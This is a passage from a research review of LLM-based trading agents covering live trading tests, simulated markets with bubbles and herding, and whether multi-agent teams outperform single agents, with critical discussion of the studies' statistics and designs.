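Over four days in August, 41% of these agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for human traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may over-represent successful traders. But the simulator also made the agents' results look better, because it filled every order at the current price and ignored the regular payments that holders of these contracts make to each other. It was also about twice as slow as the real exchange to liquidate a position, that is, to close it by force when losses have nearly used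 up the money behind it.

### How settings shaped the agents' trading

Users controlled their agents with written instructions and five sliders, which set trading frequency, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification. In the second group, each step up on the risk slider went with an increase in leverage of about 0.4, for example from 5.0 times the money behind a position to 5.4. When Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions by how much prices had been swinging, the median leverage was 5.0 in every sixth of the sample, while the median return fell from −0.1% in the calmest sixth to −1.0% in the most volatile.

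Of 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed price trends and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum, though these agents held only 11% of positions. Trend-following agents with lower settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. Barton and colleagues conclude that users mostly chose their level of risk at setup. But users who chose frequent trading may also have written bolder instructions. Separating the effects of the slider and the instructions would require assigning slider settings at random.

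There is better evidence that what the agents saw affected their trades. Each prompt listed the three coins or other assets that had risen most. Agents were 1.75 times as likely to open a new position in the third-ranked asset as in the fourth, with a 95% interval from 1.49 to 2.06. The two assets had performed almost equally well, so the main difference was that only the third was on the list. Adding a fourth asset to the list could therefore change what the agents trade, even if the model stayed the same.

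Barton and colleagues also tried having agents calculate how far the price could move before a liquidation. Agents did this in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but those positions were liquidated more often than positions opened without the calculation (5.8% against 1.2%). Agents may have made the calculation more often before aggressive trades, so it needn't have caused the extra liquidations. In a separate analysis, automatically closing each position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved the average result by 39 basis points, but none of the 16 exit rules the researchers examined would have made the agents profitable.

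Live trading also revealed crowding. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in the first group bought the same memecoin within an hour. The market for it was small, so their orders probably raised the price that later agents paid. Tests with simulated money leave out this effect.

### What a few weeks can rank

Suppose two agents trade the same market, the better one earns 5 percentage points a year more in the long run, and the gap between their yearly returns has a standard deviation of 10 points. Over 50 trading days, the better agent would lead by 1.0 points on average, with a standard error of about 4.5. It would finish ahead only 59% of the time, and its lead would take 16 years to reach two standard errors.

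Short contests produce unstable rankings. In the 30-day LiveMACE test, Zhao and colleagues counted 19 to 29 cases of two models swapping order, depending on the set-up. Barton and colleagues found that agents with identical prompts could end about $3,500 apart. In one case, shifting an agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21.

The researchers also replayed 416 recorded situations with three leading models, scoring each decision by how far it fell short of the best achievable result. The models' average shortfalls were between 263.3 and 264.4 basis points and did not differ significantly. The replay covers only seven days, so one model might still be better in other markets. *LiveOption* (2026), which tests agents on options trading, also found few clear differences. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the widest gap in trading around earnings remained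 significant. Typical returns were negative in every task.

A live test of a few weeks is long enough to compare agents' habits, because each agent makes many decisions in that time. In one of Alpha Arena's stock contests, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Luck with prices is unlikely to explain a difference that large. A short live test can also show which agents hold the most cash, use the most leverage or often send orders that the software can't read. These habits help a builder predict costs and risk, but they don't show which agent will earn more.

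Running a live test for years would narrow the margin of error, but the system being tested might change, because a developer can update or withdraw a commercial model partway through. Barton and colleagues' second group used a mix of models and several families of prompts, and the platform changed its fee twice in ten weeks. The researchers recorded the prompt and settings used for each decision and recalculated the results at a single fee. Without such records, nobody could tell whether an agent's returns had changed because of the market or an update.

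Most of these tests also provide little evidence about teamwork because they used single agents. Even when a live test includes a team, one month of returns would be too noisy to show whether the team's discussions helped.

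## Artificial markets in which the agents set the price

In an artificial market, the agents' own orders, rather than historical data, set the price, and each new price goes into every agent's next prompt. Researchers can rerun such a market as often as they like, which they can't do with a live test. Xu and colleagues treat two well-known simulators of this kind, StockAgent and TwinMarket, as studies of how markets behave, not of how well agents invest.

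### One round of trading

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built an exchange with an order book, which is a list of offers waiting for a match. An agent can send a limit order, which names the worst price it will accept and waits in the book if nobody matches it. It can also send a market order, which trades at once at the best price available. One of Lopez-Lira's examples has this book, leaving out two offers to sell at far higher prices:

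| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 1,900 shares at $28.00 | 4,400 shares at $29.00 |
| 1,500 shares at $27.50 | 1,000 shares at $29.50 |
| 2,500 shares at $27.00 | 2,000 shares at $30.00 |

The last trade was at $29.00. Suppose one agent sends a market order to buy 5,000 shares and no other agent trades. The exchange fills the order from the cheapest offers first, so the agent gets 4,400 shares at $29.00 and 600 at $29.50. The market price is now $29.50, and in the next round every agent's prompt shows a rise of 1.7%. An agent told to follow trends may buy in response and push the price up again.

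Other simulators use a call auction, which collects all the orders in a round and gives every trade the same price. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) pick the price at which the most shares change hands. Suppose agents offer to buy 3 shares at up to $16 each, 2 at up to $15 and 4 at up to $13, while others offer to sell 2 shares for at least $12 each, 2 for at least $14 and 3 for at least $15. The price is set at $15, where buyers want 5 shares and sellers offer 7, so 5 shares trade, more than at any other price.

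| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| $13 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| $14 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| $15 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| $16 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The auction sets the price at $15. Five shares trade, and two of the shares offered go unsold. Even the seller who would have accepted $12 receives $15.

### Eight traders and a share worth $28

In an artificial market, the experimenter can set a share's true value and so tell whether its price is too high. This is hard in a real market, where nobody knows the true value. In Lopez-Lira's market, a share pays an average dividend of $1.40 per round and cash earns 5% per round. The share is therefore worth $1.40/0.05 = $28, because $28 in cash would earn the same $1.40 per round.

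Eight agents traded this share for 15 rounds without trading costs. All ran on GPT-4o and differed mainly in their instructions. Two had no particular strategy, two were optimists, two were speculators, and two were market makers, who offer to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it.

When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28. When it started at $56, it was still far above $28 at the end. Lopez-Lira suggests that under these conditions the agents correct low prices better than high ones. But the market contained two optimists and no pessimists, which could produce the same asymmetry. The paper describes markets with equal numbers of optimists and pessimists but reports price results only for the two unbalanced ones, and it doesn't say how often Lopez-Lira ran each. Since repeated runs of one agent can differ widely, two price paths are weak evidence for a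 general tendency.

The finding that agents obey their instructions is more convincing, because it comes from many separate decisions. Lopez-Lira showed agents prices ranging from a tenth of the true value to three and a half times it. Value investors tended to buy below the true value and sell above it, while trend followers paid less attention to the true value. In the market simulations, agents followed their instructions even when doing so lost money. In slides from November 2025, Lopez-Lira writes that the models "do not care about money, unless instructed to do so". If that is right, an agent's profit in such a market may reflect its assigned role more than the model's ability.

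The slides also describe a market in which nine agents could post messages. Two influencers praised the share, four herd followers repeated the praise and bought, and the price rose from $28 to $30.80. Two value investors sold to the followers at the top. The influencers then called the share overvalued, and the price fell back. A contrarian's warning had no effect. The experiment shows how a few agents can move a price when others follow them. Lopez-Lira had set up the four followers to be open to social influence, so their behavior isn't evidence that language models follow the crowd by nature.

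### Larger markets with news and a forum

StockAgent (2024) adds loans for its agents and a forum where they read and write posts. The agents trade shares in two invented companies, one in chemicals and one in technology, and forecast prices. The experimenter can vary the agents' starting capital, the interest rate, the borrowing limits and events such as financial reports. *Shachi* (2025), which rebuilds the simulation within a more general framework, uses the original set-up with 50 agents, ten simulated days and three random seeds. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), changing the underlying model in StockAgent's experiments changed how the market behaved. Results from these markets may therefore not hold for a different model.

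Yang, Zhang and colleagues aimed for more realism in *TwinMarket* (NeurIPS 2025). They had 100 GPT-4o agents trade ten indexes of Chinese companies, each covering one industry, in a simulation of 15 June to 15 November 2023. They based the agents' profiles on the measured habits of 639 users of a Chinese investment site. One profile describes a man from Hubei who quickly sells anything that has gained more than 10% but holds on to losing investments. Each day the agents read forum posts and news, updated a written statement of their beliefs, and could then trade and post. A call auction set the prices, which could move by at most 10%.

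Like real prices, the simulated prices had more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, and their turbulent days clustered together. This is a weak test of realism because, as Yang and colleagues note, older simulations with simple fixed rules reproduce the same features. An instruction to sell winners quickly is also close to a rule written in English, although they present their market as free of such rules. The simulation stopped early if a price moved beyond set limits, which would cut short the least realistic runs.

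In one simulation, prices and the agents' average optimism rose and then collapsed together. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a self-fulfilling bubble, in which optimistic agents buy, their buying raises the price, and the higher price justifies their optimism. But rising prices could also have made the agents optimistic in the first place.

Their rumour experiment is better evidence about cause, because they changed the news themselves. They replaced the day's main news with invented bad news, such as a shipping company's coming bankruptcy, and sent it to the best-connected agents. The ratio of selling to buying rose from 0.495 to 0.997, the agents' valuations were 27.5% lower than in the normal market, and prices fell sharply.

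With 1,000 agents, the simulated index had a correlation of 0.77 with the real one, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the simulation captures the real market's main trends. However, two indexes that drift in the same direction for five months will correlate strongly even if their daily moves are unrelated. Yang and colleagues also report a "max cross-correlation" of 0.9998 with no time lag. At zero lag this should equal the ordinary correlation of 0.77, so they probably didn't subtract the averages first. Without that step, almost any two price series score close to 1.

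The agents also read real news from 2023 and saw real company names, and GPT-4o's training data covers most of the period. TwinMarket therefore lacks one of the main advantages of an artificial market, which is having no real history that the model could have learned in training. Markets with invented companies have that advantage, although a model may still have been trained on descriptions of the experiment itself. For example, Ouyang and Sui's design follows a famous 1988 study of price bubbles.

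### Whether models create bubbles depends on the model

In that 1988 study, people traded an asset whose true value they could work out, and prices often rose far above that value. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of experiment with language models. The models varied less in strategy than humans do and didn't reliably produce large bubbles, so Henning and colleagues warn against using them as stand-ins for human traders.

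Later studies did find bubbles. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), some models drove the price to as much as 14.9 times the true value. Markets with five Qwen3-14B agents and one agent running another model produced a bubble in every run. Ouyang and Sui tested fourteen models in markets of either 20 agents running one model or 24 agents split between two models. Their agents expected recent price moves to continue, and they sold shares that had gained while keeping those that had lost, as many human investors do.

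Ouyang and Sui then changed the prompts. Bubbles were smaller when the prompts discouraged such habits and larger when the prompts encouraged them, which is strong evidence that the habits contribute to bubbles. Only an artificial market allows this experiment, because researchers can't rerun a real bubble with more cautious traders.

The agents don't always reach the right price, even without a bubble. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that prices in an order-book market were further from the level at which supply meets demand when language models traded than when humans did.

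### Acting alike without copying

If 80 of 100 agents buy on the same morning, they may be imitating each other, or they may have reached the same conclusion separately because they run on the same model and read the same news.

Some evidence suggests that models imitate less than people do. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding and found that models relied mostly on their private information, while humans were more likely to follow the market. The models did herd when explicitly guided to. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* contrasts these results with a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts.

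Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured similarity without any imitation. They gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and removed the part of each answer that the gap between price and true value explained. If the remainders were independent, they would cancel out in a large market. With an average correlation ρ between agents and a variance σ² for each agent, the variance of the average over *N* agents is

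$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

The second term doesn't shrink as more agents join. Ross and colleagues estimated it at 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. By this formula, averaging over 100 agents reduces variance only about as much as averaging over two independent ones. Agents that all run on one model could be even more alike, so a market with 100 copies of GPT-4o may contain far less variety than its size suggests.

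More capable models had more similar remainders. The evidence is weaker than the reported significance implies, because the 21 pairs analyzed came from only seven models.

Similarity among agents can make market prices more or less accurate. Ross and colleagues let agents trade alongside random traders while the true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Each market used a single model, and the agents saw the true value. The price stayed closer to that value when more of the traders were language models. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round asserting that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of these agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its baseline. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 42% of orders pushed the price in the right direction. The comments also told the agents to trade on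 the lower estimate, so part of the damage may come from obedience rather than poor judgment. Each condition had only three runs, but an effect of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Who pays for a profit

When trading is free, a trade only moves wealth from one agent to another. In Lopez-Lira's influencer market, anyone who sold a $28 share for $30.80 gained $2.80 at the buyer's expense. Dividends and interest bring in new money, but an agent can do better than the group as a whole only if others do worse. The value investors profited because the experimenter had included four herd followers to buy from them. With more value investors in their place, there might have been nobody willing to pay $30.80. We therefore can't infer from their profit what the same agents would earn against the professional firms and other traders in a real market.

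The whole group can also appear to make money. In markets without an end date, Lopez-Lira values shares at the last market price. An agent that holds $1 million in cash and 10,000 shares and never trades is worth $1.28 million when the price is $28 and $1.56 million when it is $56. If the agents bid the price up to $56, every account shows a gain, although the shares still pay the same dividends.

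These markets are more useful for finding out why agents act together. Barton and colleagues' live agents, which all used the same model, rushed to buy the same memecoin. The trades alone couldn't show whether the agents were reacting to each other's buying or had reached the same decision separately. In an artificial market, a researcher could hide recent prices and other agents' messages from half the agents and see whether they still bought.

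A researcher could study a trading team in the same way. Most agents in these simulations are rivals, but one trader could be a team with its own analysts and internal debate. The researcher could run the market many times with the debate and many times without it, keeping the opponents and the asset's true value the same. The difference in profit would show how much the debate helped against those opponents, though it might not help against others.

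## Do teams earn more than single agents?

A team of agents can beat the market even if its teamwork adds nothing, because a single agent with the same model and information might have earned as much. Few studies apart from LiveMACE, the live test by Zhao and colleagues, have tested whether it would. The clearest result in favour of teams is a backtest in which a team earned four to six percentage points a year more than a single agent. In the live test Agent Market Arena, however, a single agent earned more on average than two of the three other designs.

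### What has to stay the same

To measure the effect of teamwork, a researcher has to test the team and the single agent under conditions that differ only in how the work is organised.

| Keep the same | What could pass for teamwork otherwise |
|---|---|
| Model | Better judgment from a stronger model |
| Data and tools | An extra news feed that would help one agent just as much |
| Trading rules | Profits from selling short, if the single agent can only buy |
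| Days and assets | A good month or a lucky choice of stock |
| Computing budget | The benefit of thinking longer or answering several times |

A comparison with buying and holding can't show whether using a team raised returns, because the two strategies differ in several other ways. The TradingAgents team, for example, had a reasoning model, access to news and company financial statements, and the freedom to sell short. Any of these could have put it ahead of buying and holding, even without a debate between agents.

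Xiao and colleagues' team makes eleven model calls per decision, so a simple way to match its computing is to have one agent answer the same question eleven times and follow the majority. The amount of computing may still differ, because a call that includes a long debate uses more than one that includes a page of prices. It is safer to let both sides read and write the same total amount of text.

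Researchers can't fix the share of money in stocks in advance, because choosing it is part of the team's job, but differences in that share can still make a comparison misleading. *FinHEAR* (2025) describes a trading system with a risk module that adjusts the size of its positions. With the module switched off, the system always invested all its money, and its drawdowns grew. A fairer control would keep a constant share invested, equal to the full system's average.

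### Removing one part at a time

Many builders never test a single agent and instead remove parts of their team. In ContestTrade, where agents compete for influence, Zhao and colleagues removed four parts separately and then all of them together:

| Version | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.80% | 3.12 | 12.41% |
| Without the model judges | 50.55% | 2.57 | 13.48% |
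| Without the research tools | 43.75% | 2.08 | 20.55% |
| Without the data agents' contest | 42.85% | 2.01 | 13.47% |
| Without the researchers' contest | 32.83% | 1.78 | 16.70% |
| Without any of these | 3.01% | 0.07 | 26.63% |

The contest among research agents, which decides how much capital each one gets, made the largest difference. The experiment therefore measures the value of dividing money this way, but it doesn't show whether several research agents earn more than one. Removing the research tools takes away information, which would probably hurt a single agent too.

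Each figure comes from one run over the same six months. If ContestTrade's runs varied as much as those of Wang's single agents, the difference between two runs of the same version would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. A 20-point gap would then be hard to explain by chance, but the 2-point gap for the judges could easily be chance. However, a system that makes 50% in half a year may well vary more from run to run than Wang's agents did.

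In HedgeAgents, Li and colleagues found that removing the budget meeting affected returns more than removing either of the other two kinds of meeting. But an optimiser sets the budgets at that meeting, so the loss could come from removing the optimiser rather than the discussion.

### An analyst that helps one team and hurts another

*Toward Expert Investment Teams* (Miyazaki, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) tests a team of agents that ranks the 100 largest Japanese companies once a month. Four analysts study price patterns, financial figures, company reports and news, and a sector agent adjusts their scores. A portfolio manager then combines the scores with a macro agent's view of the economy. The team buys the highest-ranked stocks and sells short an equal number of the lowest-ranked, which removes most of its market exposure. Every version of the team used GPT-4o, traded from September 2023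 to November 2025, and was run 50 times.

The researchers also compared two sets of instructions. In the detailed set, the price analyst received ready-made indicators and the analyst of financial figures received standard ratios. In the brief set, both received raw numbers. The table shows how removing each agent changed the Sharpe ratio of a 50-stock portfolio:

| Agent removed | Detailed instructions | Brief instructions |
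|---|---|---|
| None (ratio of the full team) | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Price analyst | −0.66 | +0.40 |
| Financial figures analyst | +0.20 | +0.34 |
| Company reports analyst | +0.33 | +0.26 |
| News analyst | +0.25 | −0.57 |
| Macro agent | +0.16 | +0.41 |

With detailed instructions, the team did better when any one agent except the price analyst was removed. With brief instructions, it did better without the price analyst and worse without the news analyst. So if removing an analyst hurts one team, that is only weak evidence that the same analyst would help another.

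Miyazaki and colleagues didn't remove several agents at once or test a single agent. Since most of the specialists lowered the ratio, one agent with the price indicators might have matched the full team. The 50 runs average out the model's randomness, but they all use the same 27 months in one market.

The detailed instructions raised the full team's ratio from 0.63 to 0.90 without changing how the agents were organised. Miyazaki and colleagues attribute much of such systems' performance to how well the prompts prepare the data. A single agent could use the same prepared data.

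### One agent doing every job

In *AlphaCrafter*, Yuan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave a single agent the work of their whole team. In the team, mining agents propose formulas for ranking stocks and test them on past data. A screening agent picks the formulas that suit current conditions. A trading agent then tries up to three portfolio settings in a backtest and uses the one with the best Sharpe ratio, provided it meets certain limits on risk and return. A program they call a harness controls the order of the steps and checks the results.

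The single agent carried out the same steps on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, but in one context, meaning the text that a model can see at once. In another version, Yuan and colleagues kept the team but replaced the harness with instructions in ordinary language. They ran each version ten times on large Chinese and American stocks, from January 2024 to February 2026. The table gives yearly returns, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets:

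| Version | Chinese stocks | American stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 18.88% (3.03) | 15.66% (2.91) |
| Team without the harness | 15.32% (4.02) | 14.53% (3.31) |
| Single agent | 14.83% (4.57) | 9.95% (4.16) |

The full team led the single agent by about 2.3 standard errors on Chinese stocks and 3.6 on American ones, so the model's randomness is unlikely to explain the lead. These figures are approximate because the averages leave out the most extreme runs. Without the harness, the team led by only 0.5 points on Chinese stocks, which could easily be chance. On American stocks it still led by 4.6 points, or 2.7 standard errors.

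Yuan and colleagues think the single agent loses or garbles important steps because it has to keep all its work in one context. If so, the team's advantage comes from giving each task its own context. A single agent might get the same benefit by starting each step in a new context with a short summary of the previous step. Such an agent would be hard to distinguish from a team whose agents all run on one model and work in sequence.

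This is the best evidence here that a team can earn more than one agent, but the comparison isn't fully matched. Yuan and colleagues don't report whether the two versions used the same amount of computing. The tests in both markets cover the same 26 months, so the results could differ in another period. The researchers hid the stocks' names to limit what the models could recall from training, but the only test they describe as falling after every model's training cutoff is a later live one, which had no single-agent version. A simple moving-average rule earned 21.77% a year on the Chinese stocks, more than the full team, though its maximum drawdown was over twice as large.

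### Four designs and five models

*When Agents Trade* describes a live test, Agent Market Arena, that combines each of four agent designs with each of five models. The paper can therefore compare the effect of changing the design with the effect of changing the model. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. Every agent received the same prices and news summaries and chose to buy, sell or hold once a day from 1 August to 30 September 2025.

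InvestorAgent is the single agent, with a memory of past trades. TradeAgent follows the design of TradingAgents. HedgeFundAgent has sixteen specialist agents, some of them modelled on famous investors, that report to two managers. DeepFundAgent combines news, price indicators and a memory of its earlier portfolios. Averaged over the five models, their returns were:

| Design | Tesla | BioMarin | Bitcoin | Ether |
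|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and holding | 46.9% | −6.9% | 0.7% | 18.6% |
| InvestorAgent | 25.0% | −6.1% | −4.2% | 0.7% |
| TradeAgent | −6.6% | 1.5% | −6.6% | −6.6% |
| HedgeFundAgent | −29.2% | 23.7% | −9.1% | 39.7% |
| DeepFundAgent | −4.4% | 3.3% | −1.3% | 5.4% |

Across the four assets, the single agent returned an average of 3.8%, behind HedgeFundAgent's 6.3% but ahead of DeepFundAgent's 0.7% and TradeAgent's −4.6%. Buying and holding returned an average of 14.8%. *When Agents Trade* concludes that agents consistently beat buying and holding, but only 23 of the 80 combinations of design, model and asset did so, and none did on Tesla.

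The paper's main finding is that design affects returns more than the choice of model. This finding depends heavily on HedgeFundAgent, which had exactly the same return, volatility and drawdown with all five models on every asset. The paper says the hierarchy makes the design robust, but five different models are very unlikely to produce identical results for two months. Perhaps the model didn't affect the trades, or the builders recorded one set of results five times. Xu and colleagues cite the identical results and the lack of adequate reruns as limits on what the test can show.

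Without HedgeFundAgent, the design made more difference than the model on only some of the assets. On Tesla, the average returns of the other three designs have a standard deviation of 17.6 points, compared with 7.1 for the averages of the five models. On Ether, the figures are 6.0 and 2.6. On BioMarin, they are almost equal, at 5.0 and 4.8, and on Bitcoin, the figure for designs is lower than for models, at 2.7 compared with 3.9. The paper also describes InvestorAgent's Tesla returns as tightly clustered, although they ranged from 10.57% to 40.83%.

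Extra model calls didn't reliably help either. The builders had each design follow the majority vote of its five models, which takes five times as many calls but adds no discussion among the models. With HedgeFundAgent excluded, the vote beat the average of the five models in seven of twelve cases.

The returns leave out trading costs, and it is unclear what happens when an agent answers "hold". According to the paper's description, the agent keeps its current position, but the formula gives it a return of zero for the day. If the simulator followed the formula, an agent that bought Tesla and then held it would have missed most of the stock's rise.

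Even if design matters more than the model, it doesn't follow that teamwork does, because the four designs differ in their prompts, memory, use of information and number of model calls, as well as in how many agents they have.

### Coordination or a better model?

Nguyen and Pham propose that the way agents coordinate matters more for trading decisions than the choice of model, an idea they call the Coordination Primacy Hypothesis. It predicts that changing only the coordination method will improve trading more than upgrading only the model. They offer three tiers of support but stress that none of it proves the hypothesis.

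They consider live tests, mainly Agent Market Arena, the strongest support, and read them as showing that weaker models in sophisticated teams tend to beat leading models in simple pipelines. Agent Market Arena doesn't show this. TradeAgent, which has analysts, debating researchers and a risk check, had the lowest average return of the four designs, below the single agent.

The middle tier consists of ablations. Nguyen and Pham write that removing coordination from FinCon and TradingAgents lowered the Sharpe ratio by 15% to 30%, while switching to a smaller model changed it by only 5% to 8%. But Xiao and colleagues report no test of TradingAgents without the debates or with a smaller model. Xu and colleagues later audited papers for evidence of how builders chose and tested their configurations, counting component comparisons as partial evidence. TradingAgents was the only one of the 16 applicable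 papers in which they found no such evidence.

The FinCon figure is also hard to interpret. Elsewhere, Nguyen and Pham describe the FinCon and TradingAgents ablations as removing independent risk assessment, which differs from removing coordination and could change how much stock the team holds. FinCon's results come from a single eight-month test with five runs.

Nguyen and Pham make other mistakes about these studies. They say that Apple rallied during the TradingAgents test, but the stock fell. They also say that ContestTrade traded Nasdaq-100 stocks without costs, but it traded mainland Chinese stocks and paid 0.1% per transaction.

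The weakest evidence comes from theoretical work on debates between models, none of which tests trading. It suggests that adding agents without a good communication structure brings diminishing benefits and more interference.

AlphaCrafter provides better support than any of these. Switching between GPT 5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the full team's yearly return by at most 2.2 points in either market. Replacing the team with a single agent lowered it by 4.1 points in one market and 5.7 in the other. But the three models are all leading systems of the same generation, so a much weaker model might have made a larger difference.

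### An experiment that could settle it

Nguyen and Pham propose a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of coordination method and model size while keeping the arrangement of roles, the memory and the tools the same. Suppose the results looked like this:

| | Agents only pass on reports | Agents debate |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 4% | 7% |
| Large model | 5% | 12% |

In this invented example, debate adds 3 points with the small model and 7 with the large one, or 5 on average. The large model adds 1 point without debate and 5 with it, or 3 on average. Coordination matters more than the choice of model, as the hypothesis predicts, but its benefit depends on the model, so testing only the small model would underestimate the average benefit. The experiment would also need a single-agent version with the same computing budget, because comparing two teams can't show that either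 is better than one agent.

Nguyen and Pham suggest 500 simulated trading days across rising, falling and sideways markets, but a test of that length could miss a benefit as small as AlphaCrafter's, where the Sharpe ratios of the team and the single agent differed by only about 0.5 in each market. Over 500 days, the Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.7. If two versions' daily returns had a correlation of 0.8, the difference between their ratios would have a standard error of about 0.45, so it would have to reach 0.9 to be two standard errors from zero. Each version would also need repeated runs, about 37 to detect a 3-point advantage if returns varied as much as in Wang's test.

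### When coordination pays for itself

A team might make better decisions than a single agent and still not be worth its extra cost. To judge this, Nguyen and Pham define the Coordination Breakeven Spread. Let Δ*p* be how much a given amount of coordination, *d*, improves the prices at which the team buys and sells. The breakeven spread is

$$\text{CBS}(d) = \frac{\Delta p(d)}{2}$$

The spread is the gap between the prices at which traders can buy and sell an asset, and Nguyen and Pham count it twice for a purchase and later sale. They recommend coordination only when the actual spread is below the breakeven spread. If debate improves prices by 4 basis points in total, the breakeven spread is 2 basis points. They estimate spreads of 1 to 2 basis points for large American stocks, 10 to 50 for small ones and 20 to 100 for mid-sized cryptocurrencies. At that breakeven, the rule would favour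 debate only for the large stocks.

This rule is flawed because a single agent pays the spread too. With a spread of 10 basis points, Nguyen and Pham's method charges 20 points for buying and selling, whether a team or a single agent makes the decision. If debate improves prices by 4 points, the team's net trading cost is 16 points and the single agent's is 20, so the team still does better. The spread affects the choice only if the team trades more often than the single agent. Otherwise, the benefit only has to cover the cost of the extra model calls and any loss from delay.

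Nguyen and Pham estimate that a team could lose 5 to 20 basis points as prices move against it during two rounds of debate. That would wipe out a 4-basis-point benefit for a team that trades during the day, but not for one that debates overnight and trades at the next opening.

Whether the gain from debate covers the cost of model calls depends on the size of the trades and how often the team meets. On a $10,000 position, a gain of 4 basis points is worth $4. If the team meets every day and holds the position for ten days, the model calls would cost $5 to $20 at the prices Nguyen and Pham estimate for seven agents, which is more than the gain. Li and colleagues report a much lower cost for HedgeAgents, about $15 for three years of trading. That is about 2 cents per trading day, or 20 cents for ten days of meetings.

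## Measuring how well the agents work together

Returns alone can't show whether the agents in a team used each other's work, so some researchers also study the messages the agents exchange. They record which agents took part, what each one reported and what the deciding agent did with the reports.

### One manager, five specialists

Zhao and colleagues compared single agents with manager-led teams in LiveMACE, their month-long live test. The team's manager has no tools of its own. It can call a trading specialist that reads prices and the account, a news specialist that searches the web, a coder that runs calculations, an analyst that reconciles conflicting reports, and a critic that looks for flaws in the plan. The manager must consult the trading specialist at least once per round, but the other calls are optional. An execution agent then places the orders. The same model plays every role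 and runs the single-agent baseline.

| Model | Single agent | Team | Difference in return | Difference in maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.12% | 3.60% | +3.72 points | +0.25 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.46% | 6.03% | +2.57 points | +0.49 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45% | 5.90% | +2.45 points | +0.93 points |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.83% | 2.44% | −4.39 points | +2.85 points |

Zhao and colleagues left out a fifth team, running on Grok 4.20, because the model kept repeating tool calls and once generated 1,363 of them in a single reply.

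Each return comes from one account, so we don't know how far apart two copies of the same team would have finished. Teams gained an average of 1.1 points over single agents, with a standard error of about 1.8, estimated from the spread between the four models. DeepSeek's single agent did worst and its team gained the most, while Qwen's single agent did best and beat its own team. Chance alone could produce that pattern, because a lucky single-agent run makes the team look worse.

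The larger drawdowns are more consistent, but they may have little to do with teamwork. The trading specialist is instructed to make two to four recommendations by default, and the manager is instructed to turn several of them into trades, so the teams may have taken larger positions. That would also explain why all four teams had more sharp gains than the single agents.

Other changes to the single agent sometimes helped as much as adding more agents. A single GPT-5.4 agent given written trading rules made 5.74%, almost as much as the GPT-5.4 team. A single DeepSeek agent made 5.77% with the rules and 7.09% with more tools to choose from, both well above the DeepSeek team's 3.60%. Each of these results also comes from one run, and Zhao and colleagues don't mention giving the single agents as much computing as the teams.

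### Role diversity and evidence integration

Zhao and colleagues also score the collaboration in each round from its log, without looking at the return. Role diversity measures how widely the manager spreads its calls among four of the specialists (the coder doesn't count). If the manager calls *u* different specialists, and the busiest one receives a share *p* of the calls, then

$$\text{role diversity} = \frac{u-1}{3}\times\min\left(1,\;\frac{1-p}{0.2}\right)$$

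A round with only one specialist scores zero. The second factor lowers the score only if one specialist receives more than 80% of the calls.

Evidence integration measures how many specialists' reports the manager cites. If the manager accepts evidence from *a* specialists for consideration and cites *b* of them in its final decision, then

$$\text{evidence integration} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{b}{a}+\frac{b-1}{a-1}\right)$$

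where the second fraction counts as zero if *a* or *b* is 1 or less. The collaboration score is the average of the two measures.

Suppose a manager calls the trading specialist twice, and the news specialist and the critic once each. Then *u* is 3 and *p* is 0.5, which gives a role diversity of 0.67. If the manager accepts evidence from all three and cites two, evidence integration is 0.58, and the collaboration score is about 0.63. These are the averages over all rounds:

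| Model | Role diversity | Evidence integration | Collaboration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.492 | 0.984 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.282 | 0.751 | 0.516 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.012 | 0.518 | 0.265 |

A manager that calls only the trading specialist and cites its report gets 0 for role diversity and 0.5 for evidence integration, so its collaboration score is 0.25. GPT-5.4's scores are so close to these that its manager must have relied on one specialist in nearly every round. Its team still earned 2.45 points more than its single agent. If that gain is real, it probably came from the different prompts, or from separating analysis from execution, rather than from specialists comparing views.

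A low score doesn't necessarily mean the manager did a bad job. Its instructions call for "selective collaboration, not reflexive collaboration", so it should consult the critic or the news specialist only when doing so might change the decision. Following this advice loses it points for role diversity. On 16 April, GPT-5.4's manager consulted only the trading specialist, found no conflict to resolve, sold a cryptocurrency and bought shares in Nvidia and Apple. The round scored 0.25, although the account gained 3.63% over the next day, against 1.28% for the single agent.

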